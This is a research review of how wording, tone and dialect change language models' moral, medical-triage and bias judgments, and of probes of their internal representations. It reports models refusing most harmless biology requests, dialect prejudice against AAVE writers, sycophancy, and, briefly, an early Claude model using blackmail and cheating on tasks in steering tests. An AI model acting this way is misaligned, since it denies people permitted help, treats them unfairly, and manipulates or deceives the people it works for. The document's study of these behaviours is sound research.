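Changes in wording can sway people at least as much as models. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They added vivid descriptions of suffering ("terrified screams"), spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, or replaced strangers with family.

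Adding vivid suffering, family ties or stated benefits to a dilemma shifted the answers of 22 models, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points and nearly always towards breaking the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, vivid suffering shifted answers by 10.5 points, family ties by 12.2 and stated benefits by 8.3. The models reacted about as strongly as people did, but most responded more to stated benefits than to suffering or family ties.

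These additions change more than tone. Screams are evidence of how much someone is suffering, and many people believe they owe more to their family than to strangers. Someone who changed their answer would not necessarily be making a mistake.

### Judging the writer

A model may also judge people by how they write. Linguists study this kind of prejudice with the matched-guise method, in which people hear or read the same content in two varieties of a language and rate the speaker. Any difference in the ratings must then come from the variety.

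Valentin Hofmann and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), their main result was that the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but judged the writer negatively when only the dialect implied it. Hofmann's team also linked dialect to the models' decisions about people's employability and criminality. Their study is the best-known evidence that wording affects the models' legal judgments.

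Later models still show the prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models from nine organisations rated texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Standard American English. All 19 rated the AAVE texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, and all these differences were statistically significant. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, 14 of them significantly so, and 16 rated them as less intelligent, 11 significantly so. AAVE has consistent grammatical rules, so its use doesn't justify these lower ratings.

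The models Hofmann tested gave more favorable judgments when race was stated explicitly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect had the opposite effect, increasing bias in every model and for every trait. Comparing two writers directly also increased the bias, which is worrying for employers who use a model to rank applicants.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that models associated African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive", and Nigerian Pidgin with a separate set of stereotypes. It measured the probabilities of words rather than decisions, so it doesn't show how often someone would lose a job or a home because of the association.

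Unlike the leaning towards "no", this bias closely resembles a human one, since researchers have long documented dialect prejudice in housing markets. Training may reinforce the model's bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, for bias against African American Language. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, such models are about 4% less accurate on text in that variety and steer conversations towards mainstream English.

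### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

A gardener who asks how to kill the weeds in a driveway is making a harmless request, but the word "kill" also appears in dangerous ones. When a model refuses a harmless request like this, it is called over-refusal, the counterpart of over-triage.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models rarely refuse the harmless questions in older test sets. But on a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, 23.6% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5 got no proper answer. The model refused 6.2% of the prompts, and a separate classifier, which screens requests before or during the reply, blocked the other 17.4%. As with ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, software around the model can react to a message quite differently from the model.

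Refusals are much more common in some subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested requests about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless ones 91.7% of the time, based on 12 prompts run five times each. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time across all the prompts, including riskier ones.

Putting the same prompts in four other framings greatly changed some of these refusal rates. Nova Pro refused none of the prompts in three framings and 86.7% in the fourth. Opus 4.7 was far more consistent, but only because it refused nearly everything, with an overall rate that stayed between 94% and 100%.

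A high refusal rate doesn't prove that alarming words are the cause, because Opus 4.7 may have been reacting to the subject of biology, however calmly the researcher wrote. To isolate the effect of wording, a test would have to make the same harmless request in alarming and in neutral words.

Refusals also differ in severity. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to refuse fewer harmless requests, uses a five-point scale. A reply at level 2 may decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative, while one at level 5 may scold the user or end the conversation. A single refusal rate can count both the same way.

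### Politeness, rudeness and emotional appeals

Evidence conflicts on whether being polite to a chatbot gets better answers, and the effects are small. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history in five tones. ChatGPT-4o answered 80.8% of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones, a difference equal to two questions out of 50.

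*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude wording lowered GPT's and Llama's accuracy by about 3 points on philosophy questions, and Llama's by 1.9 points on professional law. Very polite wording also lowered GPT's accuracy in philosophy, by about 2 points, and Gemini's accuracy hardly changed with tone. Differences this small could come from any rewording of the question, even one that doesn't change its tone.

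A larger effect in an earlier study is a poor guide to current chatbots. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) reports that Zarra and Chiheb found polite prompts made replies 14.1% more linguistically sophisticated. They tested only one model, from 2019, with 82 million parameters, and more sophisticated replies are not necessarily more correct.

Emotional appeals also have mixed effects. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel and Liang (2026) tested prompts that expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity. Positive emotion made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic. Zhao and colleagues found that emotional sentences barely changed average accuracy on medical exam questions, but they got more reliable gains when they chose the emotion to suit each question. This suggests that the emotional sentences had helped on some questions and hurt on others.

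### Comparing the effects

The studies measure different things, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. The first row comes from the 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues.

| Judgment | Change in wording | Effect on models | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the patient manage at home? | Dramatic language | 12.9 points more flips than noise | Not tested |
| Who is at fault in a quarrel? | First-person retelling | 13 to 16 points more flips than noise | Not tested |
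| Is this behaviour wrong? | Question reversed | 9.8 to 33.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Should someone break a moral rule? | Vivid suffering added | Mostly 5 to 15 points | 10.5 points |
| What is the answer to a test question? | Very polite or very rude wording | About 2 to 4 points of accuracy | Not tested |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare, and their effects are similar. But the quarrel study offered four main verdicts instead of two, which left more room for minor changes. Across all its edits, 42% of the changed verdicts still agreed with the original on whether the narrator was to blame.

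Wording therefore seems to affect judgments in other subjects as well as medicine. Within each subject, the effect depends heavily on how difficult the case is. In the quarrel study, verdicts that no one was at fault changed at least three times as often as verdicts against the other party, and verdicts were easiest to change on posts where a model's answers were inconsistent. Huang found that the effect of the answer format largely vanished in dilemmas where a model strongly favored one answer. ChatGPT Health likewise changed its advice mainly in edge cases. Tone may seem to have little effect on test questions with one correct answer partly because fewer of them are close calls.

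## When should wording change a judgment?

Counting changed answers shows that wording affects a judgment, but not whether it should. One view is that the facts alone determine how urgent a case is. The person with the tight chest is in the same physical condition whichever of the five messages they send, so a model whose advice differs between the messages must be wrong at least once. The opposing view is that the reader has only the message to go on, and the way someone writes may be evidence of something they left out. A sensible reader would then take the wording into account, as a doctor considers how pale a patient looks.

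### When style carries no information

The two views make different assumptions about what the reader knows. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, divides whatever produces a text into content, which includes everything that directly causes the correct answer, and style, which is everything else. If *y* is the correct answer, *c* the content and *s* the style, wording should make no difference when

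*p*(*y* | *c*, *s*) = *p*(*y* | *c*).

In words, once a reader knows the content, learning the style doesn't change the probability of any answer.

Content here means every fact that bears on the answer, and a real message contains only some of those facts. Suppose a patient is grey and sweating, doesn't think to mention it, but is frightened enough to write "please help". Deleting those words wouldn't change the patient's health, but they are evidence that the list of symptoms is incomplete. The condition can therefore fail for the reported facts even when it holds for the full set.

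Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses restaurant reviews to show that a word can predict a review's sentiment without determining it. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a favourable review, but replacing "sushi" with "pizza" in a complaint leaves it a complaint. Eisenstein argues that only knowledge of the subject can show which associations a model should ignore. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a test of whether a model's output stays the same when an irrelevant attribute of the text changes, but the analyst must still decide what is irrelevant.

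Most experiments on models change the wording of a case without changing the correct answer. For example, a researcher adds alarmed language to a calm person's message, so the alarm has no connection with anyone's health. Nothing in the model's input shows that the alarm was added. A model that has learned a real association between alarm and danger may therefore get the edited message wrong, even though the same association would help with genuine messages. A change of answer is easier to call an error when no plausible association could justify it, as when the edit only adds stray spaces.

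*Sense and Sensitivity* tests whether models change their recommendations when physicians do not, which avoids having to decide what is irrelevant. Its researchers acknowledge that an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove that two versions of a case are clinically equivalent. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between two options in cases that turned on a patient's values. Paraphrasing the values changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, not significantly more than the 3% that changed when the cases were simply rerun. Reversing the values changed far more. The reversal is a useful control because a model that ignored the patient's values would also give stable answers when they were paraphrased.

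### What worry predicts

There is good evidence that worry can be informative. Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues studied 11,338 calls to a medical helpline in Copenhagen (*Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage*, 2020). Callers rated their worry from 1 to 5, with 5 the most worried, while waiting for an answer. Hospitals admitted 5.1% of all the patients within 48 hours, but 11.3% of those whose caller had chosen 5. In the published counts, 29% of the admitted patients had a caller who chose 5, compared with 12% of the others.

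The odds of admission were 6.1 times as high at maximum worry as at minimum worry. The ratio fell to 3.1 after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, earlier illnesses, the broad reason for the call and whether the patient was the one calling. Worry therefore overlaps with those facts, and a reader who knows them but still gives worry its full weight counts them twice. The researchers didn't adjust for specific symptoms, and doing so might have reduced the ratio further. The study also can't rule out that showing worry itself makes patients more likely to get a hospital bed.

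Parents' worry can also come before measurable signs of illness. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian health service where staff asked "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs. Among more than 24,000 children, most of those whose parent or carer expressed concern never needed intensive care, but 6.9% did, compared with 1.8% of the others. After adjustment, concern was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. In about 19% of cases, staff recorded the concern before any vital sign was abnormal, typically by more than seven hours.

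In both studies, people answered a direct question about their worry. Neither study measured how much a reader can learn about someone's worry from an exclamation mark or from the phrase "it's probably nothing".

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 patients report the same facts, and those facts alone suggest a 20% chance of an emergency, so 200 of the patients have one. Suppose also that 30% of the patients with an emergency use minimising words, compared with 60% of those without one. Then 60 patients with an emergency and 480 without one use minimising words. Of these 540 patients, 11.1% have an emergency.

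Bayes' rule gives the same result. If *E* is an emergency and *m* is a message with minimising words,

*P*(*E* | *m*) = *P*(*m* | *E*)*P*(*E*) / [*P*(*m* | *E*)*P*(*E*) + *P*(*m* | not *E*)*P*(not *E*)]

= (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.111.

The decision to send the patient in also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Suppose a needless visit does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 9. If the chance of an emergency is *p*, keeping the patient at home has an expected harm of 9*p*, and sending them in has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Sending them in does less expected harm when *p* is above 10%. *The threshold model revisited* credits the medical version of this reasoning to Pauker and Kassirer.

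| Chance from the facts alone | With minimising words | Without minimising words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.1%: send in | 30.4%: send in |
| 15% | 8.1%: keep at home | 23.6%: send in |

Only the second patient's advice depends on the wording, although the first patient's estimate falls further (by 8.9 points rather than 6.9). The last column matters because, if minimising words lower the estimate, their absence has to raise it, or the estimates will be too low on average. If minimising words were equally common in both groups, every figure in a row would be the same and the wording should never change the advice.

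With these numbers, the two versions lead to different advice whenever the facts alone suggest a chance between about 6% and 18%. A perfectly rational judge would therefore change its advice in borderline cases but not in clear ones, much as ChatGPT Health did with edge cases. That pattern doesn't show whether a model is using wording well or badly. A change in advice also doesn't show that the estimate has moved far, since even a drop from 11% to 9% crosses the threshold.

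How far an estimate should move depends on how people with and without emergencies talk. Nobody seems to have measured how often each group uses minimising words when patients report the same facts. Many patients minimise out of politeness or fear of making a fuss, so the true frequencies may be much closer than 30% and 60%. Without those measurements, treating "it's probably nothing" as strong reassurance is a guess, and a model that does so could lead a sick person to stay at home.

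### Where each model draws the line

Someone who considered the two mistakes equally bad would send patients in only if the probability were above 50%. The same minimising words would then change the advice for cases between about 36% and 67%, instead of between 6% and 18%. Two models with different thresholds could therefore update their probability estimates identically in response to wording but change their advice in entirely different cases.

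Models differ in where they draw this line. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* used each model's probabilities and recommendations to estimate how much more weight it gave to avoiding a missed emergency than to avoiding a needless referral. This ratio varied widely across models and reasoning settings when the prompt didn't specify one.

The same researchers re-examined the ChatGPT Health cases. ChatGPT Health had sent only 48% of the clear emergencies to emergency care, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless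 referrals. But the 64 emergency messages were versions of just two medical emergencies. And at the same false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed ChatGPT Health to catch more emergencies than it did, so a badly placed threshold can't explain all its errors.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* shows how thresholds can produce both under-triage and over-triage. In the main test, from March 2026, each chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency for 112 invented psychiatric cases, 28 at each level. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), but in 763 of their 786 errors they rated the case as too urgent.

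| Correct answers | Routine | Within a week | Within 24–48 hours | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 chatbots | 46% | 20% | 52% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 7% | 25% | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 68% | 48% | 75% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 14% | 93% | 79% |

Sorting cases into four levels of urgency requires three thresholds. GPT-5.4's threshold for an emergency was so low that it missed none, but it also called three-quarters of the 24–48-hour cases emergencies. Llama 4 Maverick had a low threshold for the 24–48-hour level and a high one for an emergency, so it rated most of the milder cases as too urgent and 6 of the 28 emergencies as not urgent enough.

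To check whether misplaced thresholds caused the errors, the researchers relabelled the answers. If a chatbot habitually says "within 24–48 hours" when "within a week" is correct, a fixed rule can replace the first answer with the second. Using each chatbot's answers to messages written by Claude Opus 4.6, they fitted a rule that could not reverse the order of any two urgency levels. They applied the rules, unchanged, to answers about messages written by GPT-5.4. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%. Accuracy improved for all 13 chatbots that were still available, and none caught fewer emergencies.

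The chatbots had evidently ranked the cases better than their labels suggested. But both sets of messages described the same 112 cases, so the rules might work less well on new ones. The correct labels are also disputable, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time on average.

Some of the missed emergencies look more like reasoning errors. In one case, a person with severe panic had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 chatbots recommended help within 24–48 hours rather than immediately, generally because the person had no suicidal plan, psychosis or obvious physical collapse. They recognized the danger but gave too much weight to the absence of these more familiar warning signs.

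### Is it fair to use a style that predicts risk?

Even an accurate association between style and risk may be a bad reason to give someone less care. Among 1,000 patients whose reported facts suggest a 15% chance of an emergency, sending everyone in causes 850 needless visits. Under the same invented frequencies as before, keeping the minimisers at home avoids 510 of those visits but misses 45 emergencies. If one missed emergency counts as much as nine needless visits, the 45 count as much as 405 visits, which is less than the 510 avoided, so the policy reduces total harm. But all the harm from the missed emergencies falls on 45 people who were in danger and happened to play it down.

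One common standard of fairness, equalised odds, requires a model to catch the same share of real emergencies in every group. Here the model catches every emergency among patients who speak plainly and none among those who minimise their symptoms. Veitch and colleagues point out that formal definitions of fairness usually conflict with one another, so choosing between them is an ethical decision.

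The association may also differ between groups. Suppose that in one community people say "it's probably nothing" equally often whether or not they are in danger. The phrase then carries no information about their risk, but a model that has learned the population average will still lower its estimate of that risk from 15% to 8.1% and advise them to stay home. Correcting for this would mean guessing the patient's community from their writing, and models that make such guesses already tend to judge speakers of some dialects unfairly.

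Listeners can also miss or disregard a person's worry. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* found that parents with a foreign accent often rated their worry as high, but call-handlers often ignored or interrupted them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) raises a related concern about models whose answers depend on phrasing. People differ in language proficiency, culture and dialect, and those who know how to phrase a request get more reliable help.

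Using style to guess at a person's background is sometimes acceptable. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, give the example of someone who asks what "color" a football is. The American spelling suggests an American football, so "brown" is a helpful answer. They propose asking whether the adjustment does more good than harm, whether it breaks laws such as those against discrimination, and whether people would accept it after discussing it, with users informed and able to consent. In the invented example, keeping minimisers at home passes the first test if only the total harm counts. It would probably fail the last, since few patients would agree to receive less care for being polite.

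A compromise would be to let wording raise the urgency of a case but never lower it. This would protect patients who apologise for asking, but it would lead to more needless visits. It also wouldn't be entirely fair, because in a crowded emergency department people who express alarm would go ahead of equally sick people who don't.

### Asking instead of guessing

A chatbot that is unsure what the wording means can ask, just as a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can look for more information. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model that Pauker and colleagues published in 1980, with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor does nothing further, above the upper one the doctor treats, and in between the doctor looks for more information.

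In the example, the model might ask whether the tightness now comes on with less effort than it did at first. Suppose 60% of patients with an emergency and 10% of the others would say yes, whether or not they minimise their symptoms. For the patient who started at 15%, the answer matters far more than the tone.

| Answer | If the model ignores the minimising words | If it takes them into account |
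|---|---|---|
| Yes | 51.4%: send in | 34.6%: send in |
| No | 7.3%: keep at home | 3.8%: keep at home |

Once the person answers a follow-up question, the advice is the same however the model treats wording. The question has to be specific, because someone who plays down a symptom will probably play it down again when asked how bad it is. The answer must also be able to change the advice. In an obvious emergency it can't, so asking only delays help.

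Many tests give models no credit for asking for missing information. The instructions in the study of 15 chatbots prohibited follow-up questions, so a chatbot that needed one more fact had to guess.

A model can ask people how worried they are, as the Australian staff did, instead of inferring it from punctuation. This gives quiet people the same chance to express concern as dramatic ones. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues cite a study of 200 helpline calls in which fewer than 2% of callers were invited to say how they felt. But collecting the answer isn't enough. In *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response in out-of-hours telephone consultations*, a trial with 11,413 calls, showing call-handlers the caller's rating on screen made no detectable difference to how many patients got a face-to-face consultation, and the call-handlers did not use the rating systematically.

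Some people will read only one reply and never answer a chatbot's follow-up question, so the chatbot can include the question in its advice. For example, it can tell someone with chest tightness to call an ambulance if the tightness comes on at rest or doesn't ease within a few minutes, and to see a doctor promptly even if neither happens.

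## What does sensitivity to phrasing show about what a model represents?

Suppose a model advises the person with the tight chest to see a doctor today when the message is calm, but to wait and see when it begins "It's probably nothing". There are at least three explanations for this change, and they predict different things, so the change doesn't by itself show that the model has no grasp of the case and only reacts to words.

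One explanation for sensitivity to phrasing is that the model has no stable representation of the situation. A representation is a pattern in the model's internal calculations that carries information, such as how dangerous a case is. If the pattern is unstable, the information about danger should change or weaken with the wording, and no method of reading the model's internal state should recover it equally well from every version.

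Another possible explanation is interference, where the model represents the danger in much the same way in both tellings, but the wording disrupts how it uses that information to answer. If so, the danger should still be detectable in the model's internal representations when the advice changes, and a different answer format or a reminder of the danger should make the advice consistent again.

The model may also represent the speaker and respond to that representation. "I feel silly asking" suggests someone who hopes to hear that all is well, and a model may produce the reply such a person would welcome. If so, its advice would vary with the speaker's apparent mood or wishes, and changing the information it has about the speaker would change the advice even if the symptoms stayed the same. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a speaker's manner can be evidence.

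All three may be true of the same model, so the evidence has to show how much each contributes.

### Recognising a style without correcting for it

*BayesBench*, from July 2026, tests whether models work out how a person tends to talk and then use that knowledge. It covers seven open models, Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7, 14 and 32 billion). The study split each of 100 medical cases into five to eight facts. A second copy of the same model played the patient and revealed one fact per message in one of four styles. The accurate patient reported symptoms plainly, the minimiser played them down, the hypochondriac exaggerated them and resisted reassurance, and the "cyberchondriac" was fixed on a self-diagnosis that could be wrong.

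As the messages came in, the researchers asked the model to choose the patient's style and one of four levels of urgency: emergency, urgent, observation or routine. They recorded the probability of each answer letter and rotated the options so that any preference for one letter would cancel out.

Larger models recognised the styles better. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest model gave the correct style a probability of about 0.80, compared with 0.25 for guessing, while the smallest stayed much closer to guessing. But the average error in judging urgency hardly changed as the messages came in, and the models that were best at recognising styles were not reliably best at judging urgency.

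The researchers then asked about urgency again, this time stating the style that the model had rated most likely. The error fell for several of the medium-sized and large models. These models evidently had useful information about the speaker that their earlier urgency judgments did not reflect, as interference predicts. However, a general warning that some patients exaggerate and others play things down might have reduced the error as much, and the experiment did not include one as a control.

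Style can't explain most of the mistakes, because the models also made them with accurate patients. They recognised nearly all the emergencies, but they also labelled many urgent cases as emergencies, and their error rates on urgent cases ranged from 54% to 95%. In observation cases, the smaller models tended to choose "urgent" and the larger ones "routine". Five of the seven models gave the correct level a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower after talking with an accurate patient than after receiving the same facts without a conversation. For the two largest models, the difference was small enough to be noise.

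A separate task in *BayesBench* produced a similar gap, though it didn't involve patients or tone. The models saw 50 film ratings from one of four types of viewer, with the titles hidden, and had to infer the viewer's type and predict their rating of another film. The researchers measured each answer's distance from the one given by Bayes' rule, from 0 (identical) to 100. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the viewer's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. The larger model was better at inferring the type but worse at predicting the rating, so the failure to use an inference isn't limited to cases involving anxious or stoical patients.

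Larger models' advantage in recognising styles may be smaller than it appears, because each model talked to a copy of itself and a larger model probably plays a more convincing hypochondriac. Giving every model the same messages would have tested recognition separately from the ability to write in a style.

### Guilty and defensive narrators

*BayesBench* also used 100 quarrels from "Am I the Asshole?". The simulated narrator was neutral, conceding (full of guilt) or defending (sure of being right). The models were less inclined to blame the narrator in conversation than when they read the same facts passively. Larger models reduced this bias as they received more evidence.

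The narrator's style made little difference to the average error of the final verdicts. The three styles were within one standard error of each other for every model when cases with and without a narrator at fault counted equally. But style can affect verdicts without changing this average much. If a guilty tone makes a model more likely to blame every narrator, its error falls when the narrator was at fault and rises when they weren't, and the two changes partly cancel. The largest Llama model's verdicts show this pattern.

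| Probability that the narrator was at fault (Llama 70B) | Neutral | Conceding | Defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit blamed the narrator | 36% | 51% | 41% |
| Reddit didn't blame the narrator | 6% | 11% | 7% |

Reddit users blamed the narrator in only 14 of the 100 posts, so the first row is uncertain. The smaller models show no consistent shift.

The replies changed more clearly than the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the conversations with the 14 narrators who were at fault. When narrators blamed themselves, the models argued against that deserved blame in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. Narrators who defended themselves got more sympathy at the other party's expense. Opus judged 72% of the supportive remarks to these narrators unwarranted by the facts given so far, compared with 60% for neutral narrators and 56% for those who conceded.

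In one conversation, a brewery worker admits taking home damaged beer although the boss has forbidden it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model replied that it wasn't judging, and gave a final probability of 6% that the worker was in the wrong. The 70-billion-parameter model agreed that the boss had a valid reason, and gave a final probability close to 100%. Both models adapted to a guilty speaker, but only the larger one also treated the admission as evidence of wrongdoing.

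### Reading a model's internal state

*BayesBench* infers what a model represents from its answers to extra questions, and those answers may be as sensitive to wording as the original ones. Other researchers look inside the model. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of often thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from them. A linear probe computes

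score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *h* is an activation, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A probe for truth should give true statements higher scores than false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, so researchers speak of a "truth direction".

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

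When a probe works on calm messages but fails on alarmed ones, the model may still represent the information in another direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes that failed even though a linear probe could still have recovered the truth. The failed probes were trained on examples where the true answer was also the one the model had been told to give, so they could have learned to detect either the truth or the instructed answer.

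Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this problem by training new probes on each altered version of the text. They used ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of true and false statements. They altered the statements by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, using unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negating them, and translating them into French and Spanish.

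Probes of Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false statements with an AUC of at least 0.96 when the statements were simple and unaltered. Most of the alterations made the probes less accurate. The drop was usually larger when the altered text had a higher perplexity, which means the model predicted it less well. Accuracy also fell on questions that the model normally answered correctly. With one kind of probe, Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, was the least robust, and Gemma 3 4B was the most robust.

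This is the best evidence for unstable representations, since a probe trained on misspelled statements should have separated true from false even if the model represented truth differently in them. But the probes read only the activations at the last token, and an odd word order or stray punctuation changes which token comes last. Heavy typing errors can also make a statement unreadable to anyone. Haller and colleagues concede that their alterations are artificial and that natural paraphrases would be a better test, though harder to automate. A false claim about a capital city also differs from a patient's description of two weeks of symptoms, which contains many words that support the same conclusion.

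Evidence from ordinary paraphrases is mixed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction in small open models trained to give wrong answers. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. The researchers didn't fit a new direction to the paraphrases, so the activations may still contain the information along a different direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for correct answers still had an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. That test was easier because the paraphrases only added an opening phrase, such as "Simply put", to an unchanged answer.

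### Is the danger readable when the advice is wrong?

Probes can often find danger that the model's answer doesn't mention. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used 400 cases that physicians had labeled hazardous or benign. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the best probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's answers identified only 45% of the hazardous cases.

The paper treats this difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But the 45% depends partly on the model's threshold for raising an alarm, which may be too high, while AUC depends only on how well the probe ranks the cases. The probes also scored above 0.95 at every layer, including the earliest, where the model has processed little beyond the individual words. They may have learned that certain words occur more often in hazardous cases.

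*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) applied probes for emergencies to the case description and to the token where the model commits to a decision. The ranges in the table cover two answer formats.

| Model | AUC at the case description | AUC at the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87–0.88 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.99 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Qwen | 1.00 | 0.49–0.53 |

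The answer format made almost no difference to how well the probes worked at the description. In Qwen, at the layer the researchers examined, probes detected the emergency almost perfectly at the description but no better than chance at the decision. This is roughly the pattern that interference would produce inside the model. But the researchers caution that the model may not use a signal that probes can read, and that a signal missing from one layer may be present in another.

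*CG-Probes* (2026) found a single direction for medical urgency and another for psychological urgency in numerical encodings of patients' messages. When used for triage, the medical probe missed fewer emergencies than the language model it was meant to replace as a safety check.

Frontier models sometimes fail to act on information they have already written down. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision left it out. An automatic scorer identified these cases, and it would also count a model that considered the step and rejected it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate because it readily chose some action, often the wrong one.

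These results make it likely that models have some information about danger, but they are less informative about the cases where tone matters most. A probe that separates emergencies from harmless complaints may not help to choose between "see a doctor this week" and "see a doctor today", the kind of choice that rewording usually changes. A direct test would apply one danger probe to calm, alarmed and minimising versions of the same borderline case and compare the probe's scores with the model's advice.

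### Emotion in the words or in the situation?

Anthropic has looked for representations of emotion in its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave an "emotion vector" for each one, a direction in the model's activations that represents, for example, fear or calm.

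The researchers changed a single digit to test whether these vectors follow the words or the situation. In both versions, a user cheerfully writes that they feel really great, have just taken Tylenol and would like more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening, in the other. The model's early layers showed no clear difference, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the overdose. It was responding to what the dose meant, despite the user's cheerful tone.

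Other tests also showed early layers following words and later layers following meaning. Text saying that someone was not feeling an emotion activated that emotion's vector in the early layers almost as much as text saying that they were, but the activity had almost disappeared by the late layers. The late layers also responded differently to an identically worded sentence about a couple's anniversary party depending on whether the marriage had been going well or badly.

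In one prompt, similar to the minimising patient, the user has had sharp chest pains for a few weeks but is "sure it's nothing to worry about". Claude did not accept the reassurance, and said early in its reply that it needed "to be direct". Across eight such prompts, the emotions active at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated (0.11) with those active just before the reply. The emotions active just before the reply better predicted its emotional tone. The model also had separate, nearly unrelated directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. It used these same directions for any two characters, not only for a user and a chatbot.

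Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore represents both the situation and the speaker's feelings, as the third explanation requires. Some of these vectors also influence behaviour. In a test scenario, an early version of the model used blackmail more often when the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" vector, and less often when they strengthened "calm". But the experiments that changed behaviour concerned the model's preferences, blackmail, cheating on tasks and sycophancy, not medical advice. To show that a frightened patient gets different advice because the model represents the fear, researchers would have to weaken that representation and see whether the advice changed.

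Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it. On dialogues set aside for testing, it picked the right one of 15 emotions 76% of the time. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues used to train it. This failure is a reason to be careful about probes in general.

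### When does a model believe something?

If a model's advice changes with the wording, does it believe that the patient is in danger? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that predicting text well may require keeping track of what is true. They are replying to sceptics who say that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next token. This objection, they argue, confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not for knowing the truth, but people came to know many truths because knowing them was useful.

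Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. The last column applies them to an imagined danger score that a probe reads from a model.

| Criterion | What it requires | For the tight chest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on matters the model should have learned | Typical angina scores higher than a stubbed toe |
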